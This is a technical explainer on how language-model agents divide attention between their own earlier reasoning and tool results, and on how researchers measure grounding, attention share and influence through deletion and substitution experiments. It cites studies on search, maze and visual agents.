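# How language-model agents weigh their own reasoning against tool results, and how grounding is measured

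## What is an agent run, and when is its answer grounded?

A language-model agent is a large language model that a surrounding program connects to tools such as a search engine, a database or a command line. When the model writes a tool request, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer. The tools often replace information that the model would otherwise supply from its training, which may be out of date or wrong.

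By the end of an agent run, the model's context contains both the results its tools returned and the text it wrote for itself along the way. The model can base its answer on either, or on neither. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell which, and even someone who reads the full transcript can misjudge this, because an answer that matches a tool result may have come from somewhere else.

### The loop

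The usual form of the cycle goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which had a model alternate between "thoughts" and actions. Only actions produce observations, because a thought doesn't affect anything outside the model. So no new evidence can contradict a mistaken thought until a later action tests it.

One complete attempt at a task, from the user's request to the final answer, is a run. With $T$ turns it has the form

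$$(r_1, a_1, o_1), (r_2, a_2, o_2), \dots, (r_T, a_T, o_T),$$

where $r_t$ is the model's own reasoning in turn $t$, $a_t$ is the tool call (or several calls at once) and $o_t$ is the tool result. The last action contains the answer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, write the step from one turn to the next as

$$(r_t, a_t) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid C_{t-1}), \qquad o_t = \mathcal{E}(a_t).$$

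Here the context $C_{t-1}$ contains the user's question, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the record of earlier turns, all as one long text. The model $\pi$ samples its next reasoning and call from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different continuations. The environment $\mathcal{E}$ returns the result of the call. Notation differs between papers. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) labels the result of action $a_t$ as $o_{t+1}$, and in some other work $r_t$ means a reward.

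Zhang and colleagues print a run that illustrates the notation. The question is how many hectares a politician had consolidated by the time of his suicide in 1898, according to a 2012 archaeological publication. The model is Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model (one whose internals anyone can download) from Alibaba. In $r_1$ it splits the question into four parts, and in $a_1$ it runs two parallel searches, neither of which finds the source. It identifies the right paper only in turn 13, when it searches the text for "suicide". Another search in turn 14 returns a sentence with the figure of 404 hectares, and after some checking the model settles on the correct answer, 404, in its reasoning in turn 17. Across Qwen models of 4 to 35 billion parameters, tool results made up over 85% of the content by the end of such a run.

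### What stays in the context

Laying out the record "as one long text" hides a choice. The program may carry the model's earlier reasoning forward or leave it out. Chen and colleagues give both versions as update rules. With each result numbered like the call that produced it, and $\oplus$ for appending, they come to

$$C_t = C_{t-1} \oplus r_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t \quad \text{(reasoning kept)},$$
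$$C_t = C_{t-1} \oplus a_t \oplus o_t \quad \text{(reasoning dropped)}.$$

Under the second rule, the model's context includes its earlier tool calls and their results, but not the reasoning behind the calls. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, found this wasteful. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), discarding reasoning when the next round of messages arrived, as the company's earlier R1 model did, forced the model to reason through the whole problem again at each tool call. V3.2 keeps its reasoning while only tool messages arrive and discards it when the user writes again. It keeps tool calls and results in both cases.

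Other developers draw the line in a similar place. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* instructs developers to remove the earlier reasoning of its open-weight gpt-oss models once they have given a final answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* requires developers to send its Claude models' reasoning back unaltered with each tool result. The word "turn" can mislead readers of these documents, because Anthropic counts an entire sequence of tool calls as one turn, and OpenAI seems to do the same in its guide for developers. According to that guide, models before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning "from earlier turns" by default and GPT-5.6 models include it. That difference affects what is kept from one run to the next.

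Reasoning can still be lost in the middle of a run. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface discards it after every request, according to company documentation quoted in a developer forum thread, *Chat Completion API with reasoning Models*. Some agent programs, such as Roo Code and Terminus, pass tool results to the model as user messages, so under DeepSeek-V3.2's rule each result erases the reasoning before it.

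At the other end, the model in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) carries all its reasoning forward. The paper reports consistent gains over a version without the earlier reasoning, with the largest in deep search and software engineering. According to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 has one setting that keeps reasoning even after a new user message and another that discards it at that point. It is hard to isolate how much retention itself contributes. Chen and colleagues cut reasoning per decision by 42 to 81.5% in two models when they ran dialogues as tool calls with reasoning kept, but that comparison changed both the format and the retention.

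Tool results can also be removed from the context during a run. The research agent in *MiroThinker* (2025) keeps all its reasoning and actions but only the most recent tool results, which lets it make up to 600 tool calls within a context of 256,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Anthropic's *context editing* can likewise replace the oldest results with a placeholder. The model may then base its answer on a result it can no longer read, relying only on its own notes. The answer is still grounded if the result supports it, because grounding depends on what the tools returned during the run, whether or not it is still in the context at the end.

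### Attention in outline

Attention is the operation by which a model, as it produces a token, draws on the tokens before it. A model has many layers, and each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For the current position a head computes a query vector $q$, compares it with a key vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ so far, and turns the scores into weights:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})},$$

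where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then mixes a third set of vectors, the values, in these proportions and passes on the result. Each head in each layer has its own weights, so there is no single number for how much a model attends to a tool result until someone decides how to average. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 16 heads and 8 or 10 layers, at the first token of each piece of reasoning, and then added up the weights of all tokens in a segment. That sum is the segment's attention share. Their three Qwen models have ordinary attention in only every fourth layer. The other three use a variant, linear attention, that entered no part of the measurement, so whatever those layers carry over from a tool result is missing from the figure.

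### Grounded, correct, faithful

Suppose a user asks how many people a company employs. The agent queries a staff directory, which returns 4,120. From its training the model remembers 3,900. An answer is grounded if the tool results of the same run support it, and it is correct if it matches the world. The invented case can come out in four ways:

| | The company employs 4,120 | The company employs 3,900 |
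|---|---|---|
| The agent answers 4,120 | grounded, true | grounded, false |
| The agent answers 3,900 | not grounded, false | not grounded, true |

The lower left cell is under-reliance on the tool, because the directory was right and the model used its own figure. The upper right cell is over-reliance, because the model used a stale directory figure even though it remembered the right one. A test that only compares answers with the true headcount marks the lower right cell as fully correct, although nothing the agent looked up supports its answer. If a test checks only grounding, the wrong answer from the stale directory passes.

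*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a program computes facts about the area within walking distance of a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi and puts them into the prompt as a short brief. The benchmark labels every claim in the model's reply by source (the brief or training) and, separately, by correctness. Each case also contains a false premise that the brief refutes. Across sixteen configurations of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, each sampled ten times per case, resistance to the false premise depended more on the model's family and generation than on its size. Scores for correctness about the world did not capture this difference. The paper is a single-author preprint covering only three locations, and the models call no tools, so the benchmark tests how they use supplied evidence, not how they gather it. A claim can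 also be based on the brief and still be wrong. For example, the brief's population count is a modelled estimate of residents, which may be low for a street full of office workers, and a model could wrongly conclude from it that the street is quiet.

Reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually drove the answer, which is a separate question from whether the answer is grounded. If the agent answers 3,900 and its reasoning reads "the directory probably counts contractors, so the older figure is safer", the answer is not grounded, but the reasoning may be faithful. If the reasoning instead reads "the directory confirms 3,900", it misreports the directory and cannot be a true account of where the number came from. An answer can also be grounded when the reasoning is unfaithful, as when a model cites the directory for 4,120 but would have given that figure from memory anyway.

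Many papers use "faithful" to mean what this report calls "grounded". *SCOPE* (2025) defines faithfulness as how accurately a text reflects the input context, and notes that a text can be factual and still unfaithful. Perez uses the word in much the same way. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of agent errors by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), defines a faithfulness error as a departure from the user's input. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) compares the competing terms and finds that "faithful" most often means consistent with the question and the previous steps, but can also mean that a text accurately describes the model's internal reasoning. From here on, this report uses "faithful" only in that last sense. Outsiders can hardly check this kind of faithfulness for some commercial models. Anthropic, for example, shows developers a summary of the reasoning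 written by a different model.

### Attention share, influence and textual support

Researchers who ask whether an agent "used" a tool result measure one of three things. Attention share is how much of the model's attention weight goes to the result's tokens. Influence is how much the answer or the next action changes when someone removes or alters the result. For example, a researcher can change 4,120 to 4,600 in the directory's reply, run the model again from there, and see whether the answer changes. Textual support is how well the text of the tool results supports the answer, regardless of what happened inside the model. Any one of these measures can be high when another is low.

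The attention a tool result receives is different from its influence on the answer. An attention weight sets how much of a token's value vector a head mixes in, but not what that vector contains or what later layers do with the mixture. A single digit that receives very little weight can therefore decide an answer, while a long page of search results can collect weight over thousands of tokens without changing it. A tool result can also influence the answer indirectly. If the model copies "headcount 4,120" from a directory into its reasoning in turn 2, it can attend to its own note in turn 9 and ignore the directory, although the directory still determined the number. Zhang and colleagues offer a rough check. When they hid old tool results, to which their models paid little attention, accuracy still rose by 3.7 to 8.1 percentage points in the three configurations whose attention they had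 measured. However, the agents also made about 20 to 49 more tool calls per question once the old results were hidden, which may explain some of the gain.

Deleting a passage tests whether an agent still needs it at that point, but can miss the passage's earlier influence if its content survives elsewhere. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports such deletions for agents that write code. An agent's score fell from 0.872 to 0.675 when all of its earlier reasoning was deleted, and to 0.760 when only the latest piece was deleted. It stayed at 0.872 when only the latest piece was kept. Yet once the relevant code was on disk, deleting the reasoning that followed made no difference, presumably because the older reasoning had already had its effect and its content survived elsewhere.

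Textual support differs from both influence and attention. If the directory returns 4,120 and the model also remembers 4,120, the answer is fully supported even if the model would have given it without the directory. If the model instead remembers a different number and compromises on 4,000, the tool result has influenced the answer, but no source supports it. An error message can also have a large influence while supporting nothing, by leading the model to give up on the tool and answer from memory. Attention doesn't guarantee support either, since the model may attend closely to 4,120 in order to reject it.

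The three also differ in who can measure them. Measuring attention shares requires access to a model's internals, which most commercial systems don't provide. Textual support can be scored for any model whose tool results and answers are on record. Measuring influence requires editing a run and continuing it, which has become more restricted. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, several recent Claude models return an error if a developer changes anything that came before an earlier block of reasoning. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to newer accounts on four other models. An experimenter who changes the directory's reply from turn 2 and wants the model to continue from turn 9 must therefore remove the affected reasoning, so the experiment changes both the reply and the reasoning.

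## How is attention divided between reasoning and tool results?

In Zhang and colleagues' study of open-weight search agents, the models' earlier reasoning received about twice as much attention as earlier tool results (53.7% versus 25.6% of the attention weight, averaged over three Qwen models). The rest went to other text, such as the standing instructions, the user's question and the step in progress. Tool results filled most of the context, so the difference per token was much larger.

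### Measuring the shares

Zhang and colleagues measured attention in finished runs on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. They passed each transcript through the model again and recorded attention at the first token of each reasoning step. One pass was enough because a token can attend only to the text before it. They sampled 150 runs for each of three set-ups. One used Qwen3.5-4B with BM25, a keyword search method. The other two used Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with AgentIR, a retriever that reads the agent's current reasoning along with its query. They included only steps with at least five earlier turns, which left about 11,400.

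The attention shares cover only the layers with ordinary attention, a quarter of all layers. The linear-attention layers compress earlier text into a running state, which could hold much information from tool results. Averaging can also hide specialised heads. If one head in sixteen attends heavily to tool results and the others don't attend to them, the average is low, even though that one head may supply all the information the model needs from them.

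A rough figure per token follows from the length of the two kinds of text. Tool results made up over 85% of the content at the end of a run, which leaves at most 15% for reasoning. On those numbers a token of reasoning received about 12 times as much attention as a token of a tool result:

$$\frac{53.7 / 15}{25.6 / 85} \approx 12.$$

The true ratio could be quite different. The token counts come from the end of runs, when tool results have accumulated, while the attention shares are averaged over steps throughout the runs. The counts also cover a wider set of Qwen models, each with three retrievers, while the attention shares cover only three model-retriever pairings. Any tool calls within the remaining 15% would raise the ratio.

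The measurement also looks only at the first token of a reasoning step, when the model is about to decide what to do next and its previous plan is clearly relevant. A later token that copies a date from a web page might attend mostly to the page, so the figures may understate how much attention tool results get over a whole step. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) averages over whole sentences of reasoning in two other Qwen models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next. However, it measures how far back attention reaches and how much different heads overlap, and neither measure separates reasoning from tool results.

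### What the models read again

Tool results get the most attention right after they arrive. Zhang and colleagues sorted the earlier turns of each run from newest to oldest and divided them into twenty equal bins. Tool results in the newest bin received about 10% of the attention weight, those in the next bin 1.7%, and those in each older bin about 0.7%. Reasoning also received about 10% in the newest bin, but its weight fell and then rose again to about 4% for the oldest turns. The newer half of the turns accounted for 80% of the attention to tool results and 68% of the attention to reasoning.

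The paper interprets the rise at the far end as the model rereading its initial plan. That is plausible, since the first piece of reasoning often breaks the question into parts, as it did in the run about the 404 hectares. The paper also considers an attention sink, a token that collects a lot of weight whatever it means, but calls this unlikely because the attention was summed over whole segments. Summing over a segment doesn't remove a sink inside it. A better argument is that sinks usually form at the very start of the context, which belongs to the standing instructions and so doesn't count as reasoning.

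The agents' behaviour fits the same pattern. Their program stores every page they retrieve, so they can reopen any of them later. They mostly reopened the page they had just found or the first one, and seldom those in between.

### Hiding old tool results

If agents hardly attend to old tool results, removing them should do little harm. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing all but the five latest results with placeholders, each listing the tool called and its arguments. The agent's reasoning, tool calls and any error messages stayed in the context, and the agent could still reopen the stored pages.

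The effect on accuracy ranged from a large gain to a clear loss. In the table, GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, and xBench-DeepSearch is a set of research questions. The tests on both used live web search, while the BrowseComp-Plus tests used the fixed collection.

| Model and retriever | Benchmark | Accuracy, all results visible | Accuracy, old results hidden | Change in points | Extra tool calls per question |
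|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, BM25 | BrowseComp-Plus | 28.9% | 35.5% | +6.6 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 72.5% | 76.2% | +3.7 | 21.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 | 68.7 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 | 48.3 |
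| GPT-OSS-120B, web search | xBench-DeepSearch | 70.0% | 78.0% | +8.0 | 33.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, web search | GAIA | 72.8% | 68.0% | −4.8 | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the spread with three regimes. In the first, the retriever is the bottleneck. BM25 found only about half of the relevant documents, so hiding old results left little good evidence, and three of the four models gained between 6.2 and 6.6 points. The fourth, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gained only 2.7, so the plateau is less flat than the paper suggests. In the second regime, a strong retriever finds the evidence but the model has trouble picking it out from everything else, and hiding old results helps most. In the third, the model is already good at filtering. Once accuracy without hiding passes about 70%, the gains mostly disappear, and hiding sometimes removes a page the model would have used.

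Models of the same size can fall into different regimes. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have the same architecture and number of parameters, but with AgentIR as the retriever, the older model gained 11.7 points from hiding and the newer one gained 3.7. With a weaker retriever, the newer model's accuracy without hiding dropped to 55.9% and its gain from hiding rose to 10.4 points.

The net change in accuracy is the share of questions that hiding fixed minus the share it broke. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, hiding fixed about three questions for every one it broke. With a net gain of 11.7 points, that ratio implies that hiding fixed roughly 18% of all questions and broke roughly 6%, or about 50 of the 830. For GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp-Plus, the ratio was about one to one, so the gains and losses nearly canceled out and the net change was almost zero. Agents used fewer total tokens than before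 on the questions that hiding fixed, but many more on those it broke, because they had to search again and reopen pages.

The missing results don't explain every broken question. The models sampled their text at a temperature of 1.0, so two runs under identical conditions would also disagree on some questions. Small benchmarks call for particular caution. The 4.8-point loss on GAIA is a net loss of five questions out of 103. GAIA is also the only row in the table without extra tool calls, so the agent seems not to have made up for the results it could no longer see. However, extra calls alone don't improve the score much, since GPT-OSS-120B made 68.7 extra calls and gained only 0.1 points.

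To find out which runs benefit, Zhang and colleagues looked at the original runs, with nothing hidden, and measured how much of what the agent had seen was relevant. For a question $q$ at turn $t$ they used the ratio

$$y_{q,t} = \frac{\text{relevant pages seen so far}}{\text{other pages seen so far} + 1}.$$

They estimated this ratio from simple features of the run, such as its length and the number of pages, and combined the estimate with a measure of the run's complexity. A classifier then used these to predict which questions hiding old results would fix. It scored 0.74 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.80 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max, both with AgentIR, but only 0.54 for Qwen3.5-4B with BM25, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the two stronger models, hiding helps a recognisable group of complex runs with little relevant evidence. This suggests that a program could hide old results selectively,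 though the paper doesn't test this.

### Imitating earlier responses

An agent that pays a lot of attention to its own earlier text may also copy it. Wan, Cao and colleagues call this conversational inertia in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026). Language models are good at picking up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. They argue that in a long run, the model treats its own previous responses as such examples, whether or not they were good.

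As the history grew, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gave a steadily rising share of their attention to their own earlier responses, while the share going to user inputs stayed about the same. The measurements covered eight text environments, including a maze, a simulated household, an online shop and several puzzles. Tool results count as user inputs here because the environment's replies arrive as user messages. Each turn adds one response and one reply, so the number of turns alone doesn't explain why only one share grows.

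Attention to earlier responses followed a diagonal pattern, in which tokens in a new response attended disproportionately to tokens near the same position in previous ones. Some of this could come from the fixed format, since every response consists of a thought and then an action. But Qwen3-8B, which had the stronger diagonal, also repeated its previous action more often than Llama did (22.2% of the time versus 17.0% in the maze, and 28.1% versus 6.0% in a crafting game).

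Earlier responses received 9.0% of attention in Qwen3-8B and 7.1% in Llama, far below the 53.7% in the search agents. The two studies measured attention differently. Wan and colleagues used only the final layer and averaged over every output token, and most of those tokens can attend to earlier parts of the same response. They also ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, so its earlier responses contained only short thoughts. A share from one study therefore can't serve as a benchmark for the other, but both studies found that old environment replies don't gain attention as a run goes on.

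An experiment in the maze gives more direct evidence that earlier actions shape later ones. Wan and colleagues started agents from the same position with one of two invented histories, either four sensible moves (left, left, up, up) or a pointless loop (right, left, right, left). At every step the maze reported the agent's position, the goal and the surrounding walls, so the agent had the information it needed in both cases, but it did far worse after the loop. The effect persisted even when the program kept only the latest six turns, long after the invented moves had dropped out of the history. The agent had presumably copied the invented moves and then copied its own copies. After the loop, agents scored 3.1 with this sliding window and 32.8 when the program instead let the history grow to twelve turns and then cut it back to the latest turn.

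The same periodic cut, which the paper calls clipping, also raised average scores across the eight environments. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history, 64.9 with the six-turn window and 68.9 with clipping. In the same order, Llama averaged 48.3, 58.6 and 59.2, and GPT-4o-mini, whose attention could not be read, averaged 64.6, 66.0 and 71.1. Clipping removes tool results along with the agent's own responses, so these scores can't show which of the two had lowered performance.

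Wan and colleagues also trained models to prefer the action they chose with a short history over the one they chose with a long history. This reduced Qwen3-8B's diagonal attention by 11% and raised its average score with clipping to 72.5. Llama improved only from 59.2 to 59.8. They don't claim to have proved that diagonal attention causes poor performance. Training changes much else in a model, and weaker diagonal attention may simply accompany more varied behaviour.

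### Attention over long conversations

Even information that a model needs throughout a conversation receives less attention as the conversation grows. Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Closes*, measured this for the instructions and facts in a system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation. Their conversations involved no tools, so the results apply to tool results only by analogy. For each turn $\tau$ they computed the average share of attention that the tokens of the response $R_\tau$ gave to the tokens of the goal $G$:

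$$\text{GAR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{L \, H \, |R_\tau|} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i \in R_\tau} \sum_{j \in G} A^{(\ell,h)}_{i,j}.$$

Here $A^{(\ell,h)}_{i,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $j$ when processing token $i$, and $L$ and $H$ are the numbers of layers and heads. Over 50 turns, this share fell by 27 to 48% from its first-turn value in versions of Mistral, Mixtral, Llama and Qwen. The drop was steepest in the first ten turns. Some decline is expected, since the weights must sum to 1 and each turn adds tokens that take part of that total.

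The lower share of attention did little harm by itself. Dongre and colleagues gave the models five facts at the start and asked for them again in later turns. At turn 50, three of the four models still recalled every fact. Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 77%, but it recalled 98% in a harder version with twenty facts, so a simple loss of access to the facts is unlikely to explain the lower score.

The researchers then restricted each token's attention to the 4,096 tokens before it, which excluded the original facts after about 20 turns. Recall of the five facts at turn 50 fell to 45% in Mistral, 19% in Mixtral, 6% in Qwen and 0% in Llama. The researchers consider Mistral and Mixtral the fairer tests because they describe both as trained with such a window. Llama and Qwen were not, which may explain part of their drop in recall.

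Mistral's recall stayed near 100% until turn 35, more than ten turns after it had lost direct access to the facts. The models had answered questions about the facts at regular intervals, so their earlier answers may have preserved them, much as an agent's notes preserve what it found in a tool result. By the later turns, Mistral failed to recall the phrase "Aurora Borealis" about 20% of the time, but "Zurich, Switzerland" 61% of the time. In the twenty-fact version, it failed on 10% of single words and 54% of the most complex items. If an agent's notes behave similarly, a product code or an exact figure from an old search result would be more likely to be lost than a simple name.

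### Is the imbalance harmful?

The imbalance may be harmless. The agent may read each tool result when it arrives, write down what matters and then work from its notes, as in the example of the headcount copied from a staff directory. But it may also overlook a detail or write down something wrong, and then work from notes that don't match what the tools returned. Attention shares can't distinguish these cases, because both predict heavy attention to reasoning and little to old results. Attention is also weak evidence of use. In the tool-selection failures that *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) examines, the models usually attended most to the correct tool and still picked another.

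The timing of attention in the search agents supports the harmless interpretation, and so do the gains from hiding old results. For the weaker models at least, notes and the five latest results were usually enough. But an accuracy gain of 11.7 points is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models had largely stopped attending to the old results. Either the old results still distracted the model despite their low share of attention, or they took up room that the agent could have used for more searching.

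The extra tool calls suggest that the agents' notes were incomplete. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents made between 20 and 92 more calls per question once their old results were removed. Some of these were probably new searches, but on the broken questions Zhang and colleagues found agents searching again and reopening pages, which they wouldn't need to do if they had written down what those pages contained.

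Wan and colleagues tested notes more directly, using a separate model to write them. On 128 research questions, they gave Tongyi-DeepResearch either a summary of everything it had done so far or, after clipping, no history at all. With only the summary, it answered before the deadline 63.7% of the time, and 37.4% of those early answers were correct. With no history, it answered early 29.3% of the time, and 56.0% of those answers were correct. The summary contained some useful information, since it raised the overall score slightly, from 25.0 to 27.7, but it also seems to have made the agent overconfident. Of 15 failed cases the researchers examined, 10 had summaries that stated uncertain matters as fact, and 7 had summaries that left out key findings. When the agent kept its latest six turns as well as the summary, 63.3% of its early answers were correct. An agent's own reasoning may be better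 or worse than these summaries, but it can fail in the same ways.

Notes can also go out of date. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compared agents that reasoned afresh at each step with agents that kept their earlier reasoning, in a task where they had to respect locks. Fresh reasoning reduced lock violations far more than keeping earlier reasoning did. Retained notes helped an agent that didn't reason at each step, but they became wrong when the environment changed. An agent that consults a database or edits files faces the same risk, while an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents mostly doesn't.

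Some tasks need the old results. Wan and colleagues ran 50 household tasks 16 times each, giving the agent either the latest six turns or a history that could grow to twelve turns before the program clipped it. With the longer history, the success rate was at least 30 points higher in nine tasks, typically because the agent had to remember which places it had already checked. In one task it was at least 30 points lower. A longer history could also keep an agent repeating the same action. In one case the agent got an unexpected reply, decided that the task was impossible and repeated "exit" until the program clipped its history.

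The harmless reading therefore seems right for most old search results in models of moderate ability. It is less safe for strong models, which can use old pages, and for tasks where exact details or the current state matter. A more decisive test would look at the questions the agent got wrong only after old pages were hidden, and check whether it had already written the missing fact into its reasoning. If it had, the loss of the original page can't explain the wrong answer.

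It is unknown why models favour their own text. One conjecture is that they learn to do so in training. Developers often train agents to predict only the tokens that the model writes itself, and leave tool results out of the training objective because the model isn't supposed to produce them. This might teach the model to rely on its own text more than on tool results. That effect isn't obvious, because predicting a correct answer still rewards a model for attending to the tool result that contains it. None of these attention studies tests the conjecture. A test would train two copies of a model on the same runs, one with tool results in the objective and one without, and compare their attention shares.

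## How can one tell what actually shaped the answer?

The most direct way to find out what shaped an answer is to change one part of the run and see whether the answer changes. Attention alone can't show what shaped it. Researchers have tested agents by deleting documents, swapping images, altering medical records and rewriting reasoning, and the results differ sharply between models. Some visual agents answered almost as well when their tool returned the wrong images, while others that were similarly accurate with the right images did much worse.

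### Attending to one tool and choosing another

*Looking Is Not Picking* measured how much attention three open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gave each tool's description just before choosing a tool. Each task listed several tools and contained a request that called for one of them. The models picked the wrong tool in 198 of 900 attempts. In 80% of these failures, the right tool's description had received the most attention, compared with 21% expected by chance.

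The paper also tested whether more attention would have changed the choice. It added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every token $j$ in the right tool's description, before the scores became weights:

$$w_j \propto \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \delta\right).$$

With $\delta = 8$, the weight of each such token grows by a factor of about 3,000 relative to the other tokens. This corrected 90.9% of the failures and made 2.7% of the previously correct choices wrong. Changing the prompt corrected far fewer failures. Moving the right tool to the top of the list corrected 18.2%, and listing it twice corrected 16.7%.

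Attention can therefore change a choice, even though the model often didn't pick the tool it attended to most. The paper attributes this to the last layers giving too little weight to the right tool's small lead. However, some of the correction was probably copying, since the boosted text included the name that the model had to produce. When the boost left out the name, it corrected 44% of the failures but made 39% of the right choices wrong. When the models wrote their calls freely instead of choosing from a fixed set of names, the same boost cut the share of correct names from 93% to 20%, and only a much smaller boost helped.

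Boosting the right tool requires knowing which tool is right. A second method did not need that knowledge. When the model was unsure, the method picked the candidate that received the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% on the same tasks but lowered it by 27 points on a scripted multi-turn airline task. These experiments concern tool descriptions, which the model reads before it acts, so they apply to tool results only by analogy.

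The dispute over what shapes a model's answer predates language-model agents. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that this didn't rule out attention as an explanation, because that depends on how "explanation" is defined, and a fair test has to consider the whole model.

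### Influence as a difference in probability

Suppose a tool returned $o_t$ in turn $t$, and a researcher replaces it with $o'_t$. Let $h$ be everything in the run between that result and the answer, including later reasoning, tool calls and tool results. If $h$ stays fixed, the influence of the replacement on an answer $y$ is

$$\Delta_{\text{fixed}} = P(y \mid o_t, h) - P(y \mid o'_t, h).$$

The formula omits everything before the tool result, which is the same in both terms. In the invented staff-directory case, $y$ is the answer 4,120, and the researcher changes the directory's reply to 4,600. If the probability of answering 4,120 falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the influence is 0.7.

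But if the model copied "headcount 4,120" into its reasoning, that note is part of $h$ and stays in place. The model then reads 4,600 in one place and 4,120 in another. If it trusts its note, the measured influence is close to zero, even though the number came from the directory. The alternative is to let the agent generate everything after the replacement afresh:

$$\Delta_{\text{afresh}} = \sum_h P(h \mid o_t)\, P(y \mid o_t, h) - \sum_h P(h \mid o'_t)\, P(y \mid o'_t, h).$$

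Now the altered reply can change the note, the next search and everything that follows. The first formula measures only the result's direct effect on the answer, while the second also includes its effects through these later steps. For most practical purposes, the second is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a result mattered. But it is noisier and takes more computation. Two continuations from the same point can differ by chance, so the researcher has to repeat the unaltered run as well.

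What the test measures also depends on the choice of $o'_t$. Deleting a result tests whether the agent needed it, while a plausible replacement tests whether its content made a difference. A blank or garbled reply may instead show how the agent handles a broken tool. A value near zero may mean that the agent ignored the result or that it already had the same information from elsewhere.

### Deleting one search result

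In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted search results one at a time and reran the agent from that point. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, could search Wikipedia up to four times and saw at most ten paragraphs per search. The questions typically required combining facts from two articles. The researchers made 23,322 deletions from a sample of 1,000 questions and compared each new run with the original on the quality of the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns.

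The median effect was zero on all three. On average, deleting a paragraph improved the answer by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and added 0.13 turns. Most single paragraphs apparently make no difference to an agent that reads several at a time.

Some search results that look useless still matter a great deal. One agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search returned a paragraph that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. That paragraph alone wasn't enough to answer the question, but the agent used her name in its next search and found the party there.

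Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore compared each paragraph's effect on the run with its usefulness to a model that read it alone. The correlation was −0.026, so one says almost nothing about the other. They also found that 35.7% of the paragraphs helped the agent without helping the lone reader, but they warn against treating this as a separate finding. Only 3.3% of paragraphs helped the lone reader and 36.85% helped the agent. If the two were unrelated, the expected figure would be

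$$(1 - 0.033) \times 0.3685 \approx 35.6\%.$$

"Helped the agent" is also a loose category, because a paragraph can count as helpful without changing the answer. The researchers rescaled the three effects by their observed ranges and added them, so one turn saved counts as much as an improvement of 0.4 in the answer's score. Some of the effects may also be accidental. Although the researchers turned off random sampling, deleting even an irrelevant paragraph changes the text the model reads and may change what it does. Swapping one irrelevant paragraph for another would show how often this happens.

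They had firmer evidence of how a paragraph passes on its influence. Names and topics that distinguished relevant paragraphs from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant paragraphs. This pattern fits the Hawaii case, but it is a correlation, and a name already in the question could turn up in both the paragraph and the query.

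### Swapping what a visual agent sees

Images allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can replace a picture with another of the same shape from the same source. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* with six open-weight models that can zoom in on parts of an image. Whenever a model asked for a close-up, they gave it one from a different, randomly chosen part of the same image and had it generate a new continuation. The table gives accuracy on V*, a benchmark of questions about small details.

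| Model | No tool | Correct close-ups | Wrong close-ups | Runs that used up all their calls, wrong close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

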